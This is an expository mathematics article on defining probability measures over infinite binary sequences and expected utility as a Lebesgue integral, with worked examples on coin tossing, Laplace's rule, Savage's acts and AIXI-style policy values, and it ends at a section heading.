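# Expected Utility over Infinite Binary Sequences: Definition, Measurability and Integrability

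## What is a probability over infinite binary sequences?

Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of how good an action's possible outcomes are. Decision theory uses it to compare actions under uncertainty, and the action with the higher expected utility is the better choice. In the usual textbook examples, an action has only a few possible outcomes, so the average is a short sum. But an outcome can also be a record that never ends, such as the results of tossing a coin forever, or everything an agent does and observes over an unlimited lifetime. Any such record can be written as an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. There are uncountably many of these sequences, so expected utility has to be an integral under a probability measure instead of a sum.

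A sum of finitely many numbers always exists, but an integral can be infinite or undefined, and some utility functions are too irregular to have one at all. To see when that happens, we first need to define probability over infinite sequences. The standard definition comes from the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950), first published in German in 1933.

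### From a finite sum to endless records

In the finite case the possibilities fall into a few events, and utility is constant on each of them. Kolmogorov defined the expectation as the sum, over the events, of the value on each event times its probability. Suppose that rain has probability 0.3 and that someone is deciding about an umbrella:

Take it: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4

Leave it: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0

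Here the utilities are 6 for carrying an umbrella in rain, 8 for carrying it in sunshine, 0 for getting wet, and 10 for walking without it in sunshine. The expected utility of taking the umbrella is higher by 0.4.

Now suppose the outcome is an infinite sequence of fair coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The flips match the first n bits of any particular sequence with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability of the whole sequence is at most 2⁻ⁿ for every n and must be 0. Every product of utility and probability is then also 0. An action that yields utility 1 however the coin lands should have expected utility 1, but summing these products gives 0.

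Using a different coin would not solve this problem. Under any probability, at most n sequences can have probability 1/n or more, so we can list all the sequences with positive probability by starting with those of probability at least 1/2, then adding those of probability at least 1/3, and so on. But no list contains every infinite binary sequence. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument proves this by constructing a sequence that differs from the kth entry of the list in its kth bit, for every k, and so is not on the list. A sum over sequences counts only the probability of individual sequences and omits any probability spread over the rest, which for the fair coin is all of the probability.

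Infinite binary sequences can also encode records that use more than two symbols. If a record uses five symbols, three bits can encode each symbol, and the bit sequences that encode nothing get probability zero. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses infinite sequences in this way to give general utility functions to AIXI, a theoretical model of a learning agent. The symbols are the agent's actions and the percepts it receives from its environment. A single binary sequence can even encode an outcome that consists of infinitely many measurements, each with infinitely many digits. *Coin tossing space*, lecture notes from the Norwegian university NTNU, uses a one-to-one match between the positions 1, 2, 3, … and pairs of positions to split one sequence into infinitely many, each of which encodes a real number between 0 and 1.

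### Cylinder sets and Borel sets

The set of all infinite sequences of zeros and ones is called Cantor space. Probabilities of single sequences carry too little information, so probability must be assigned to sets of sequences. The simplest such sets are the cylinder sets. For a finite string x, the cylinder set [x] consists of all infinite sequences that begin with x. For example, [01] contains every sequence that starts with 0 and then 1, and it splits into the cylinders [010] and [011]. Any two cylinders are either disjoint or nested.

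Finite unions of cylinders are the events that an observer can determine to have occurred or not after seeing a fixed number of bits. The MIT lecture notes *Two Fundamental Probabilistic Models* (2018) give the example "the first bit is 1, and the second and fourth bits differ". This event depends only on the first four bits and is the union of [1001], [1011], [1100] and [1110].

Many interesting events are not of this kind. For example, no fixed number of bits is always enough to determine whether at least one 1 appears, because those bits may all be zeros. This event is the union of infinitely many cylinders, [1] ∪ [01] ∪ [001] ∪ …, and its complement contains only the all-zeros sequence. Such events are included in the Borel sets, which are all the sets obtainable from cylinder sets by complements and countable unions, repeated as often as needed. Countable intersections of Borel sets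 are also Borel, because an intersection is the complement of a union of complements.

Every set containing a single sequence is Borel, and so is every countable set of sequences. NTNU mention the event that the fraction of ones tends to 1/2, which doesn't depend on any finite set of bits. This event means that for every m there is an N such that for all n ≥ N the fraction of ones among the first n bits lies within 1/m of 1/2. The condition on the first n bits is a finite union of cylinders. Each "for every" or "for all" is a countable intersection, and "there is" is a countable union, so the event is Borel. The same method works for almost any event that one can describe in terms of the bits. Exceptions take some work to construct. Holroyd and Soo (2006), in *A Non-Measurable Set from Coin-Flips*, needed the axiom of choice to build a set to which the fair-coin measure assigns no probability.

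### Probability measures, measurable functions and "almost surely"

A probability measure P assigns each Borel set a number between 0 and 1 and assigns 1 to the whole space. It is also countably additive, which means that if no two of the Borel sets A₁, A₂, A₃, … share a member, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities. For the fair coin, the event "at least one 1 appears" is the union of the disjoint cylinders [1], [01], [001], …, so its probability is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

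Kolmogorov stated countable additivity in another form, as an axiom of continuity. If no sequence lies in all of the events A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ …, their probabilities must tend to zero. The two forms are equivalent if probabilities add for any two disjoint sets. To get countable additivity from continuity, split an event into countably many disjoint pieces and let Rₙ be the union of all the pieces after the nth. The sets Rₙ are nested and no sequence lies in all of them, so their probabilities tend to zero. The probability of the event is the sum of the probabilities of the first n pieces plus the probability of Rₙ, so it equals the limit of those sums as n grows.

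An event of probability 1 happens "almost surely". Write T for the position of the first 1 in a sequence, so that T = 3 for every sequence that begins 001. Under the fair-coin measure, T is almost surely finite. The all-zero sequence, for which T is infinite, has probability zero, but it is still a member of Cantor space and a possible outcome of the coin tosses. Kolmogorov noted that although an impossible event has probability zero, an event of probability zero need not be impossible. Sets of probability zero are called null sets, and a subset of a null set need not be Borel. According to MIT, zero is the only probability that such a non-Borel subset could have without contradiction, and the measure can be extended to all such subsets in exactly one way.

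The last definition concerns functions, since a utility function gives a number to every sequence. A function is measurable if, for every threshold, the set of sequences on which its value exceeds the threshold has a probability. T passes the test easily, because the sequences with T > n are exactly those that begin with n zeros, and they form a cylinder. Consider also a utility function that awards 1/2 for a 1 in the first place, 1/4 for a 1 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on:

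f(ω) = ω₁/2 + ω₂/4 + ω₃/8 + …

where ωₖ is the kth bit of the sequence ω. If f(ω) exceeds a threshold t, then the terms up to some finite n already add up to more than t. Every sequence with the same first n bits then exceeds t too, since later terms are never negative. The set where f > t is therefore a union of cylinders. There are only countably many finite strings, so the union is countable and the set is Borel.

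### Building a measure from finite strings

Nobody could write down a probability for each Borel set one by one. Fortunately it is enough to give probabilities to finite strings. Let p(x) be the probability that the infinite sequence begins with x. Two conditions are obvious. The empty string must have p = 1, and since a sequence that begins with x continues with either 0 or 1,

p(x) = p(x0) + p(x1).

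*Microscopic Reversibility and Macroscopic Irreversibility* (2019), a paper on randomness in statistical physics, defines a "probability premeasure" by exactly these conditions. (If the probabilities of the two continuations may add up to less than p(x), the result is a semimeasure, and the missing probability needs an interpretation.) Any function p that meets the conditions determines a unique probability measure on the Borel sets. The proof has four steps.

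Let A be a finite union of cylinders, and let n be at least the length of the longest string defining them. Then A is the union of the cylinders [x] for x in some set B of strings of length n, and its probability P(A) should be the sum of p(x) over B. This sum does not depend on the choice of n, because going from n to n + 1 replaces each x in B with x0 and x1, which leaves the total unchanged by the condition on p.

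If two finite unions of cylinders have no sequence in common, then for any n large enough for both, they correspond to two sets of length-n strings with no string in common, so their probabilities add.

The third step is to prove countable additivity for these simple sets, which is unusually easy in Cantor space. If A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ … are nonempty finite unions of cylinders, then some sequence lies in all of them. Call a string good if every Aₙ contains a sequence that begins with it. The empty string is good. If x is good, then x0 or x1 is good. Otherwise some Aᵢ would contain no sequence that begins with x0, and some Aⱼ would contain none that begins with x1. The smaller of Aᵢ and Aⱼ lies inside the other, so it would contain no sequence that begins with x, which contradicts the goodness of x. We can therefore start from the empty string and add bits forever, keeping the string good at each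 step, to produce an infinite sequence ω. For any Aₙ, there is some m such that the first m bits of a sequence determine whether it belongs to Aₙ. The first m bits of ω form a good string, so some member of Aₙ begins with them, and ω must then be a member too.

This property is compactness, and MIT and NTNU both prove it bit by bit in much this way. It makes the continuity axiom hold automatically. If a shrinking sequence of finite unions of cylinders has no common member, it must reach the empty set after finitely many steps, and from then on the probability is exactly zero. In other words, a finite union of cylinders cannot be split into infinitely many non-empty, disjoint finite unions of cylinders. For example, splitting the whole space into [1], [01], [001], … leaves out the all-zero sequence.

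The half-open interval from 0 to 1 (without 0, with 1), by contrast, splits into infinitely many half-open intervals, from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, from 1/8 to 1/4 and so on. MIT's construction of length on the line therefore has to approximate each interval from inside by a closed one before it can use compactness. Kolmogorov needed a similar approximation for infinite sequences of real numbers, but sequences of bits don't require one.

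The fourth step extends P to all Borel sets, by a theorem of Constantin Carathéodory. For any set E of sequences, consider all the ways to cover E with countably many finite unions of cylinders, add up the probabilities in each cover, and let m(E) be the greatest lower bound of the totals. Then keep only those sets E that divide every other set cleanly, in the sense that

m(F) = m(F ∩ E) + m(F outside E) for every set F.

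By Carathéodory's theorem, the sets that satisfy his condition include the cylinders and are closed under complements and countable unions, and m is countably additive on them. These sets therefore include all Borel sets, and m is the measure.

Uniqueness needs a separate argument because two probability measures can agree on a collection of sets that generates all the others and still differ. MIT gives an example with two coin tosses. Under one measure the tosses are fair and independent, and under the other the first toss is fair and the second copies it. Both measures give probability 1/2 to heads on the first toss and 1/2 to heads on the second, but two heads have probability 1/4 under the first measure and 1/2 under the second. This problem doesn't arise for cylinder sets, because the collection of their finite unions is closed under intersections and complements. If two measures agree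 on these finite unions, they also agree on the limits of increasing and decreasing sequences of them, on the limits of those limits, and so on through all the Borel sets.

A probability measure on the uncountable space of infinite binary sequences amounts to a function on finite strings. *Probability Measures and Effective Randomness* (2007) uses one symbol for both the measure and the function. Stating, for each finite string, the chance that the next bit is a 1 fixes the probability of every Borel event, including events that no finite number of bits could settle.

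Without countable additivity, the probabilities of finite strings do not determine the probability of every event. Let E be the set of sequences that contain only finitely many ones. E is countable and each sequence in it has probability zero under the fair-coin measure, so countable additivity gives E probability zero. Now, for any set A, let sₙ(A) be the share of the 2ⁿ strings of length n that land in A when followed by zeros forever. If A is a cylinder, sₙ(A) equals its fair-coin probability once n is large enough, while sₙ(E) is always 1. A suitable generalised limit of these shares is therefore a finitely additive probability that agrees with the fair-coin measure on every event that depends on finitely many tosses, but gives E probability 1.

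Kolmogorov acknowledged that the continuity axiom, his Axiom VI, has no clear empirical meaning, because any process that someone can observe yields only finitely many events. "We limit ourselves, arbitrarily, to only those models which satisfy Axiom VI," he wrote, because the restriction had proved expedient in very diverse research. He described most sets in the extended system as "merely ideal events" with no counterpart in the outside world. He could still defend their use as consistent. The extension never changes a probability that was already assigned, so a calculation that uses ideal events to find the probability of an observable one cannot contradict the original probabilities. That may well be enough for a theory of prediction, but it is a weaker defence when the ideal events themselves matter, as they do for an agent whose utility depends on whether the sequence contains only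 finitely many ones.

### Fair coins, biased coins and length

Under the simplest measures, the bits are independent. For the fair coin, every string of length n has p(x) = 2⁻ⁿ, and its probability is split equally between its two one-bit extensions. The probability of a finite union of cylinders is always an integer multiple of 2⁻ⁿ for some n, but the event "the first 1 comes at an even position" has probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Large sets can have probability zero. One exercise in the MIT notes is to find the probability that every odd-numbered bit is 0. Uncountably many sequences satisfy this condition, since the even-numbered bits are free, but its probability is zero because the first 2n bits satisfy it with probability 2⁻ⁿ for every n.

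For a coin that shows 1 with probability θ, a string with k ones among its n bits has

p(x) = θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The condition on continuations holds because the next bit multiplies p(x) by θ or by 1 − θ, which add up to 1. With θ = 0.9, the string 110 has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. By the strong law of large numbers, the fraction of ones tends to θ almost surely, so coins with biases 0.5 and 0.6 put all their probability on disjoint sets of sequences. But every finite string has positive probability under both coins, so we cannot prove from a finite record which coin produced it.

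These are product measures, and the bias need not stay the same from toss to toss. NYU's *Countable product measures*, a set of lecture notes from New York University, constructs the product for an arbitrary choice of probability at each position. Suppose the nth bit is 1 with probability 1/(n + 1)². The chance that no 1 ever appears is then

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2.

The all-zero sequence has probability 1/2, so independence of the bits does not guarantee that every individual sequence has probability zero.

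The fair-coin measure corresponds to ordinary length on the interval from 0 to 1. The function f defined above maps each sequence to the number with those binary digits, so 011000… maps to 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The cylinder [011] has probability 1/8, and f maps it onto the interval from 3/8 to 1/2, whose length is also 1/8. In general, f maps the cylinder of a string of length n, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ, onto an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ.

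Some numbers have two binary expansions, just as 0.4999… and 0.5 are the same decimal number. Both 0111… and 1000… give 1/2, and both 010111… and 011000… give 3/8. The sequences that f sends into the interval from 3/8 to 1/2, endpoints included, are therefore those in [011] plus two others, 010111… and 1000…. Only fractions whose denominator is a power of 2 have two expansions. There are countably many of them, so all the extra sequences together have probability zero. NTNU show that the probability that f lands in an interval then equals the interval's length, first when the endpoints have a power of 2 in the denominator. By the uniqueness theorem, the probability that f lands in any Borel set of numbers then equals the set's Lebesgue measure.

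Because of this match, averaging a utility function under the fair-coin measure is the same as integrating a function over the interval from 0 to 1. A biased coin also produces a random number between 0 and 1, but the proportion of ones among its binary digits is almost surely θ. When θ is not 1/2, the set of such numbers has total length zero, so the distribution has no density curve whose area gives probabilities.

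### A coin of unknown bias

Often nobody knows the bias. A Bayesian then holds a prior over θ and averages the coin measures under it. Averaging preserves the condition p(x) = p(x0) + p(x1), so the result is again a probability measure on Cantor space. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 alike, a string with k ones in n bits has probability

p(x) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

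The chance that the next bit is 1 is p(x1)/p(x). Appending a 1 turns k! into (k + 1)! and (n + 1)! into (n + 2)!, and leaves (n − k)! alone, so

p(x1)/p(x) = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) derives by the same integration over the bias.

The mixture is not a product measure. Each of the first two bits is 1 with probability 1/2, but the string 11 has probability 1/3, where independence would require 1/4. A 1 in the first place is evidence for a high θ and raises the probability of a 1 in the second place to 2/3. The tosses are independent given θ, so the dependence comes entirely from not knowing θ. It makes long runs much more likely. The first nine bits are all 0 with probability 1/10 under the mixture, compared with 1/512 for a fair coin. The order of the bits doesn't affect a string's probability,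 so 110, 101 and 011 each have probability 1/12.

Other priors lead to other rules. Harold Jeffreys's prior, which puts more weight near θ = 0 and θ = 1, replaces (k + 1)/(n + 2) with (k + 1/2)/(n + 1). After ten ones in ten tosses, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 0.917 for another 1, and Jeffreys's gives about 0.955. The maximum-likelihood estimate k/n gives 1, as it would after a single toss that came up 1. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) considers all three answers for unbroken success and gives their possible inadequacy as a reason to look for a new kind of solution.

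The dissatisfaction arises because the uniform prior gives the infinite sequence of ones probability zero. The string of n ones has probability 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero as n grows. Conditioning can't raise a probability from zero, so the infinite sequence still has probability zero after any number of ones. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) plots the odd result that, after n ones, confidence that the next toss will be a 1 is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which climbs towards certainty, while confidence that all tosses will be 1 stays at zero. The same problem arises for a scientific law such as "all ravens are black", if one models ravens as draws from an infinite population with an unknown fraction of black ones. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) calls it the problem of zero prior.

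Bayes's rule is not to blame here, and neither is Cantor space. A different prior removes the difficulty. Put probability 1/2 on the coin that always shows 1, and spread the other half uniformly over θ. After n ones, the probability of the universal law is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/(2(n + 1))) = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

which does tend to 1. The cost is that somebody has to pick, in advance, which exact laws deserve a lump of probability, and a law outside the list can remain at zero for ever. The 2007 paper proposes a universal prior for this purpose, one that gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class.

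### Kolmogorov's zero-one law

A Borel event is a tail event if changing finitely many bits of a sequence never moves the sequence into or out of the event. Such events depend only on how a sequence behaves in the long run. Examples are "infinitely many ones appear" and "the fraction of ones tends to 1/2". "The first bit is 1" is not a tail event, and neither is "at least one 1 appears", since changing one bit can create or remove the only 1.

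Kolmogorov proved that when the bits are independent, every tail event has probability zero or one. The proof is short. Let A be a tail event and let B be any event that the first n bits settle. Whether a sequence belongs to A depends only on the bits after the nth, and under a product measure those are independent of the first n. (For events that finitely many of the later bits settle, this is just multiplication, and the uniqueness theorem carries it over to all Borel events.) Hence

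P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

If P(A) = 0, the claim holds. If P(A) is positive, let Q be the probability conditional on A, so that Q(B) = P(A and B)/P(A). By the equation above, Q(B) = P(B) for every event B determined by finitely many bits. The probability measures Q and P therefore agree on all cylinders, and hence on all Borel sets, including A. Since Q(A) = P(A)/P(A) = 1, it follows that P(A) = 1.

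The theorem does not determine which of the two values is correct. That usually takes a separate calculation, though sometimes a very crude one is enough. For example, the earlier coin, whose nth toss shows 1 with probability 1/(n + 1)², never shows a 1 with probability 1/2. The tail event "only finitely many ones appear" therefore has probability at least 1/2, so by the zero-one law it has probability 1.

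The zero-one law implies that some utility functions are almost surely constant. Suppose that u is measurable and that changing finitely many bits never changes its value. One example is the long-run fraction of ones, set to zero where the fraction has no limit. For each threshold t, "u exceeds t" is a tail event, so its probability is zero or one. This probability cannot increase as t rises, so it drops from one to zero at a single threshold, and u almost surely equals that threshold. If a coin has known bias θ and an agent's utility is the long-run fraction of ones, that utility is almost surely θ and the agent faces no risk.

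Without independence, a tail event can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Under the uniform mixture of biases, the long-run fraction of ones almost surely equals the unknown bias θ, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The tail event "the fraction tends to a limit above 1/2" therefore has probability 1/2.

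## How is the expected utility of an action defined?

Given a probability measure P on Cantor space and a measurable utility function u, the expected utility is the integral of u under P. To define the expected utility of an action, we must also assign a measure to the action, and decision theorists have done this in more than one way.

### From finite sums to the Lebesgue integral

A simple function is a measurable function with finitely many values. If u equals c₁ on the event A₁, c₂ on A₂ and so on up to cₖ on Aₖ, and these disjoint events cover the whole space, then

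E(u) = c₁P(A₁) + c₂P(A₂) + … + cₖP(Aₖ).

The umbrella decision was a sum of this kind. Now let u be any nonnegative measurable function. For each n, the function uₙ rounds every value of u down to a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ and replaces any result above n with n. Each uₙ is simple, and uₙ never decreases as n grows, because the grid gets finer and the cap rises. The sums E(uₙ) therefore never decrease either, and their limit, which may be infinite, is the Lebesgue integral of u. Henri Lebesgue divided the scale of values instead of the space. The sequences that share a rounded value may be scattered across Cantor space, but the sum uses only their total probability.

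Any other increasing sequence of simple functions with limit u would give the same answer. More generally, let v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ v₃ ≤ … be nonnegative measurable functions with limit u. By the monotone convergence theorem, E(vₙ) then tends to E(u). No E(vₙ) exceeds E(u), so we only have to show that their limit is at least E(u). Let s be a simple function that never exceeds u, and let c be a number slightly below 1. For each sequence ω, vₙ(ω) is eventually at least c·s(ω). The sets where vₙ ≥ c·s therefore grow with n and together cover the whole space, so by countable additivity the part of E(s) that comes from outside them tends to zero. The limit of E(vₙ) is then at least c·E(s) for every c below 1, and so at least E(s). This holds when s is any of the rounded functions uₙ, and E(uₙ) tends to E(u), so the limit of E(vₙ) is at least E(u).

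If u also takes negative values, split it into its positive part u⁺ and its negative part u⁻, neither of which is ever negative, and set E(u) = E(u⁺) − E(u⁻). The function is integrable when both terms are finite. (If one is infinite the expectation is infinite, and if both are it is undefined.)

Let T be the position of the first 1, under the fair-coin measure. The function min(T, n) is simple and has expectation 2 − 2¹⁻ⁿ, which rises to 2 as n grows, so E(T) = 2. T is infinite on the all-zero sequence, but that sequence has probability zero, so it adds nothing to any of these expectations. The utility function f from the previous section is a discounted sum of bits, with weight 2⁻ᵏ on the kth bit. Its partial sums are simple functions that rise to f, so E(f) is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that the kth bit is 1. For a coin of bias θ, E(f) = θ/2 + θ/4 + θ/8 + … = θ.

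### Adding up by levels

The same integral has a second formula, which doesn't mention simple functions. For u without negative values,

E(u) = ∫₀^∞ P(u > b) db.

Suppose that u is 5 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 5 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/2 = 2.25. Integrating P(u > b) over b ≥ 0 gives the same value, because this probability is 3/4 for b from 0 up to 2 and 1/4 for b from 2 up to 5, and 2 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 2.25. The two methods agree for every nonnegative simple function, and by monotone convergence they agree for every nonnegative measurable function. For T, the probability of exceeding b is 1 for b below 1, 1/2 for b from 1 up to 2, 1/4 for b from 2 up to 3 and so on, so the integral is 2. Using P(u ≥ b) instead of P(u > b) gives the same integral, since the two probabilities differ for at most countably many b. If u also takes negative values,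 one subtracts the integral ∫ P(u < b) db over b < 0.

*Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation* (Schmeidler and Wakker, 1990) uses the level formula as its definition because that formula makes sense even when the probability is only finitely additive. In that case, summing each value times its probability may give the wrong answer. For example, number the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as s₁, s₂, s₃, …, and take a finitely additive probability that gives each interval its length, so that each single rational has probability 0. Let Y be 1 + 1/i at sᵢ. Y always exceeds 1, and its expectation by the level formula is exactly 1, but the sum is 0. (Schmeidler and Wakker use 1/i, for which both methods give 0, so this example adds 1 to show the difference.) The two methods always agree when the probability is countably additive.

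### Savage's acts

The statistician Leonard Savage described a decision with states, consequences and acts. A state settles everything the agent is uncertain about. An act is a function g that takes each state s to the consequence g(s) that the act would have in that state. Probabilities belong to states and utilities to consequences, and the expected utility of the act is

EU(g) = ∫ u(g(s)) dP(s).

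Savage derived this formula from postulates about preferences between acts. His theorem, restated in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018), gives a probability that is only finitely additive. Here P is also countably additive.

Suppose an agent calls each toss in an infinite sequence of coin tosses before the coin lands. The state is the whole sequence of results, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The consequence is a record with a 1 for each correct call and a 0 for each wrong one. One act is to always call heads, which makes the record identical to the state. Another is to always call tails, which makes the record the state with every bit flipped. A third is to call heads first and then call the result of the previous toss each time, so for k > 1 the kth bit of the record is 1 when toss k matches toss k − 1.

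Let the utility of a record be the discounted sum f, and let heads have probability 3/4. Always calling heads has expected utility 3/4, and always calling tails has expected utility 1/4. The repeater's first call is right with probability 3/4. Each later call is right when the toss matches the one before it, which has probability 9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8. The first bit carries half the total weight, so the repeater's expected utility is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 5/8 = 11/16.

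### Policies that carry their own measures

The second definition leaves out the states. Each action, or each policy for choosing actions, has a probability measure on outcomes, and its expected utility is the integral of u under that measure. Wyeth and Hutter define the value of a policy in this way. An agent's record alternates between actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and the probability of a finite record is the product

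π(a₁) × ν(e₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁e₁) × ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) × …

where the policy π gives the chance of each action after what has happened so far, and the environment ν gives the chance of each percept. If at every step the chances of the possible next symbols add up to 1, then so do the shares of each string's continuations, and the extension theorem turns the product into a measure on infinite records. (Some environments in their theory may stop producing percepts, which leaves a semimeasure.)

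To get from Savage's definition to this one, let P_g(A) be the probability of the states that g takes into A:

P_g(A) = P(g(s) is in A).

This requires g to be measurable, meaning that for every finite string x, the states whose record begins with x form an event. The sets A for which "g(s) is in A" is an event then include every cylinder. They are also closed under complements and countable unions, so they include every Borel set. In the coin-calling game, each bit of the record depends on at most two tosses, so all three acts are measurable.

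The two expected utilities are equal because of the level formula. The states with u(g(s)) > b are exactly the states that g takes into the set where u > b, so they have probability P_g(u > b). Both integrals therefore add up the same probability at every level b, and

∫ u(g(s)) dP(s) = ∫ u dP_g.

Negative values work the same way. This is the change-of-variables theorem, and it holds even when the common value is infinite. It's safest to require that each set "u > b" be Borel, since a set that isn't Borel may have a defined probability under one policy's measure but not under another's.

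We can also treat policies as acts in Savage's sense. In de Blanc (2018), *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, the unknown state is the environment, a function that returns a percept for every finite string of actions. The policy and the environment together determine the entire sequence of percepts, so a policy assigns a sequence of percepts to each state. A random environment also fits if the state includes independent random numbers r₁, r₂, r₃, …, uniform between 0 and 1, and the nth percept is a 1 exactly when rₙ is below the probability of a 1 given the history so far. The same set of states then works for every policy.

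The measures omit which record each act produces in each state. If the coin is fair, all three ways of calling it induce the fair-coin measure on records, so every utility function on records ranks them equally. But in every state, always calling heads and always calling tails produce records that differ in every bit. Schmeidler and Wakker point out that expected utility depends only on an act's distribution over consequences. It can therefore reflect regret over what the other act would have delivered in the same state only if the consequences include that regret.

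The outcome must also include everything else that matters to the agent. If the agent also enjoys seeing heads, the record must contain the tosses, perhaps in its even positions. De Blanc defines utility on percepts alone and calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper, because it resembles assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about the families themselves. Wyeth and Hutter use histories that include the agent's actions, which only partly answers this objection.

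### Averaging over hypotheses

So far the agent has known the bias of the coin. Suppose now that heads has probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and that the prior gives these hypotheses probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The natural rule is to work out the expected utility of each policy under each hypothesis and then average under the prior:

| Policy | Heads has probability 3/4 | Heads has probability 1/4 | Average under the prior |
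|---|---|---|---|
| Always call heads | 36/48 | 12/48 | 28/48 |
| Always call tails | 12/48 | 36/48 | 20/48 |
| Repeat the last face | 33/48 | 21/48 | 29/48 |

Repeating the last face is not the best of the three under either hypothesis, but it has the highest average.

Alternatively, we can average each policy's measures first, as with the coin of unknown bias, and integrate u once under the resulting mixture. The two calculations agree for simple functions because the order of a finite sum doesn't matter, and monotone convergence extends this to every nonnegative measurable utility. A finite or countable list of hypotheses requires no new condition. Wyeth and Hutter's prior uses such a list and weights each hypothesis by 2^(-K), where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

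With a continuum of hypotheses, the probability that hypothesis h gives to each finite string x must also be a measurable function of h. Measurability then extends to the probability of every Borel set, because limits of measurable functions are measurable, and from there to the expected utility under h. Coins of unknown bias θ satisfy the condition, since a string of n bits with k ones has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is continuous in θ. The condition fails if N is a non-measurable set of numbers between 0 and 1, and hypothesis θ predicts all ones when θ is in N and all zeros otherwise. Each hypothesis is simple, but under a uniform prior the probability that the first bit is 1 would have to be the length of N, which is undefined.

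The order of averaging can matter when utility has no bound in either direction. Suppose hypothesis n has prior probability 2⁻ⁿ, and under it a fair coin toss gives utility 2ⁿ or −2ⁿ. Each hypothesis gives expected utility 0, so the average over hypotheses is 0. But under the mixture, the positive and negative parts of the utility both have infinite expectation, so the integral is undefined.

Observations change the weights. In de Blanc's definition, an agent that has seen n percepts compares policies by their expected utility conditional on those percepts, but the utility function still takes the complete sequence, past and future, as its argument. Suppose the agent calls heads on the first toss and the coin lands heads. The probability of the 3/4 hypothesis rises from 2/3 to 6/7. Before the toss, the policy of repeating the last face had the higher expected utility. Now calling heads from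 then on is better, with an expected utility of about 0.839 for the whole record, including the correct first call, compared with 0.826 for repeating the last face.

### What a finite prefix can settle

Under bias θ, the discounted sum f has expectation θ. So does the long-run frequency of ones, because it almost surely equals θ. The two utilities therefore rank coins of known bias the same way. They differ in risk, since the discounted sum has variance θ(1 − θ)/3 and the frequency has variance zero. They can also differ on individual sequences. For example, a thousand zeros followed by ones for ever has frequency 1 but a discounted sum of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

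They also differ in what we can learn from the beginning of a record. The first n bits fix the discounted sum to within 2⁻ⁿ, because the later weights add up to 2⁻ⁿ. We can therefore bound the expectation without knowing anything about the later bits. The lower bound is the average, over strings of length n, of the lowest value that any continuation could have, and the upper bound is the same average taken with the highest value. For θ = 0.9, the bounds are 0.7875 and 0.9125 with three bits, and about 0.8991 and 0.9001 with ten.

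This method cannot narrow the bounds on the long-run frequency beyond 0 and 1, because any finite prefix could be followed by all zeros or all ones. We know the expectation only from the strong law of large numbers, which describes how whole sequences behave under the measure. A finite prefix can still be evidence about the measure. With a uniform prior over the bias, the expected long-run frequency after k ones in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule. If the bias is known to be θ, the expected frequency stays at θ whatever the agent sees.

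The discounted sum is continuous, but the frequency is not. A utility function u is continuous if, for every sequence ω and every ε > 0, some finite prefix of ω determines u to within ε. In Cantor space, for each ε, a single prefix length works for every sequence. To see why, call a string unsettled if it has two continuations on which the values of u differ by more than ε. If there were unsettled strings of every length, we could build an infinite sequence with only unsettled prefixes, bit by bit as in the proof of compactness, and u would not be continuous at that sequence. Hence, for some n, no string of length n is unsettled.

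For this n, let m(x) and M(x) be the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound of u on the sequences that begin with x. Then

Σ p(x)m(x) ≤ E(u) ≤ Σ p(x)M(x),

with both sums over the strings of length n, and the two sides differ by at most ε. Nothing in the choice of n depended on the measure. The same n works for every policy and every hypothesis, so if two policies differ in expected utility by more than 2ε, their behaviour over the first n bits is enough to rank them. The argument also shows that a continuous utility on Cantor space is bounded, since finitely many strings cover the space and u varies by at most ε on each. T is therefore not continuous. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous whenever the discount weights have a finite total.

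De Blanc calls a utility function computable if algorithms can produce, from longer and longer prefixes, lower and upper bounds that converge to its value. Such a function is always continuous. If an algorithm can also calculate the probability of each finite string, the sums above give the expected utility to any accuracy, but this can take a lot of computation. For the discounted sum, an accuracy of one in a million requires going through all 1,048,576 strings of length 20, unless the sum has some structure that shortens the calculation.

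Without continuity, the method may still work for some measures. Let u be 1 if the sequence contains at least one 1, and 0 otherwise. Its only point of discontinuity is the all-zero sequence. Under the fair-coin measure, the first n bits fail to determine u with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the gap between the lower and upper bounds shrinks quickly to 0. The method fails for the coin from the previous section, whose nth toss is a 1 with probability 1/(n + 1)² and which never shows a 1 with probability 1/2. The lower bound rises to the true expectation, 1/2, but the upper bound is 1 for every n, because a 1 could always come later.

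### Values for events

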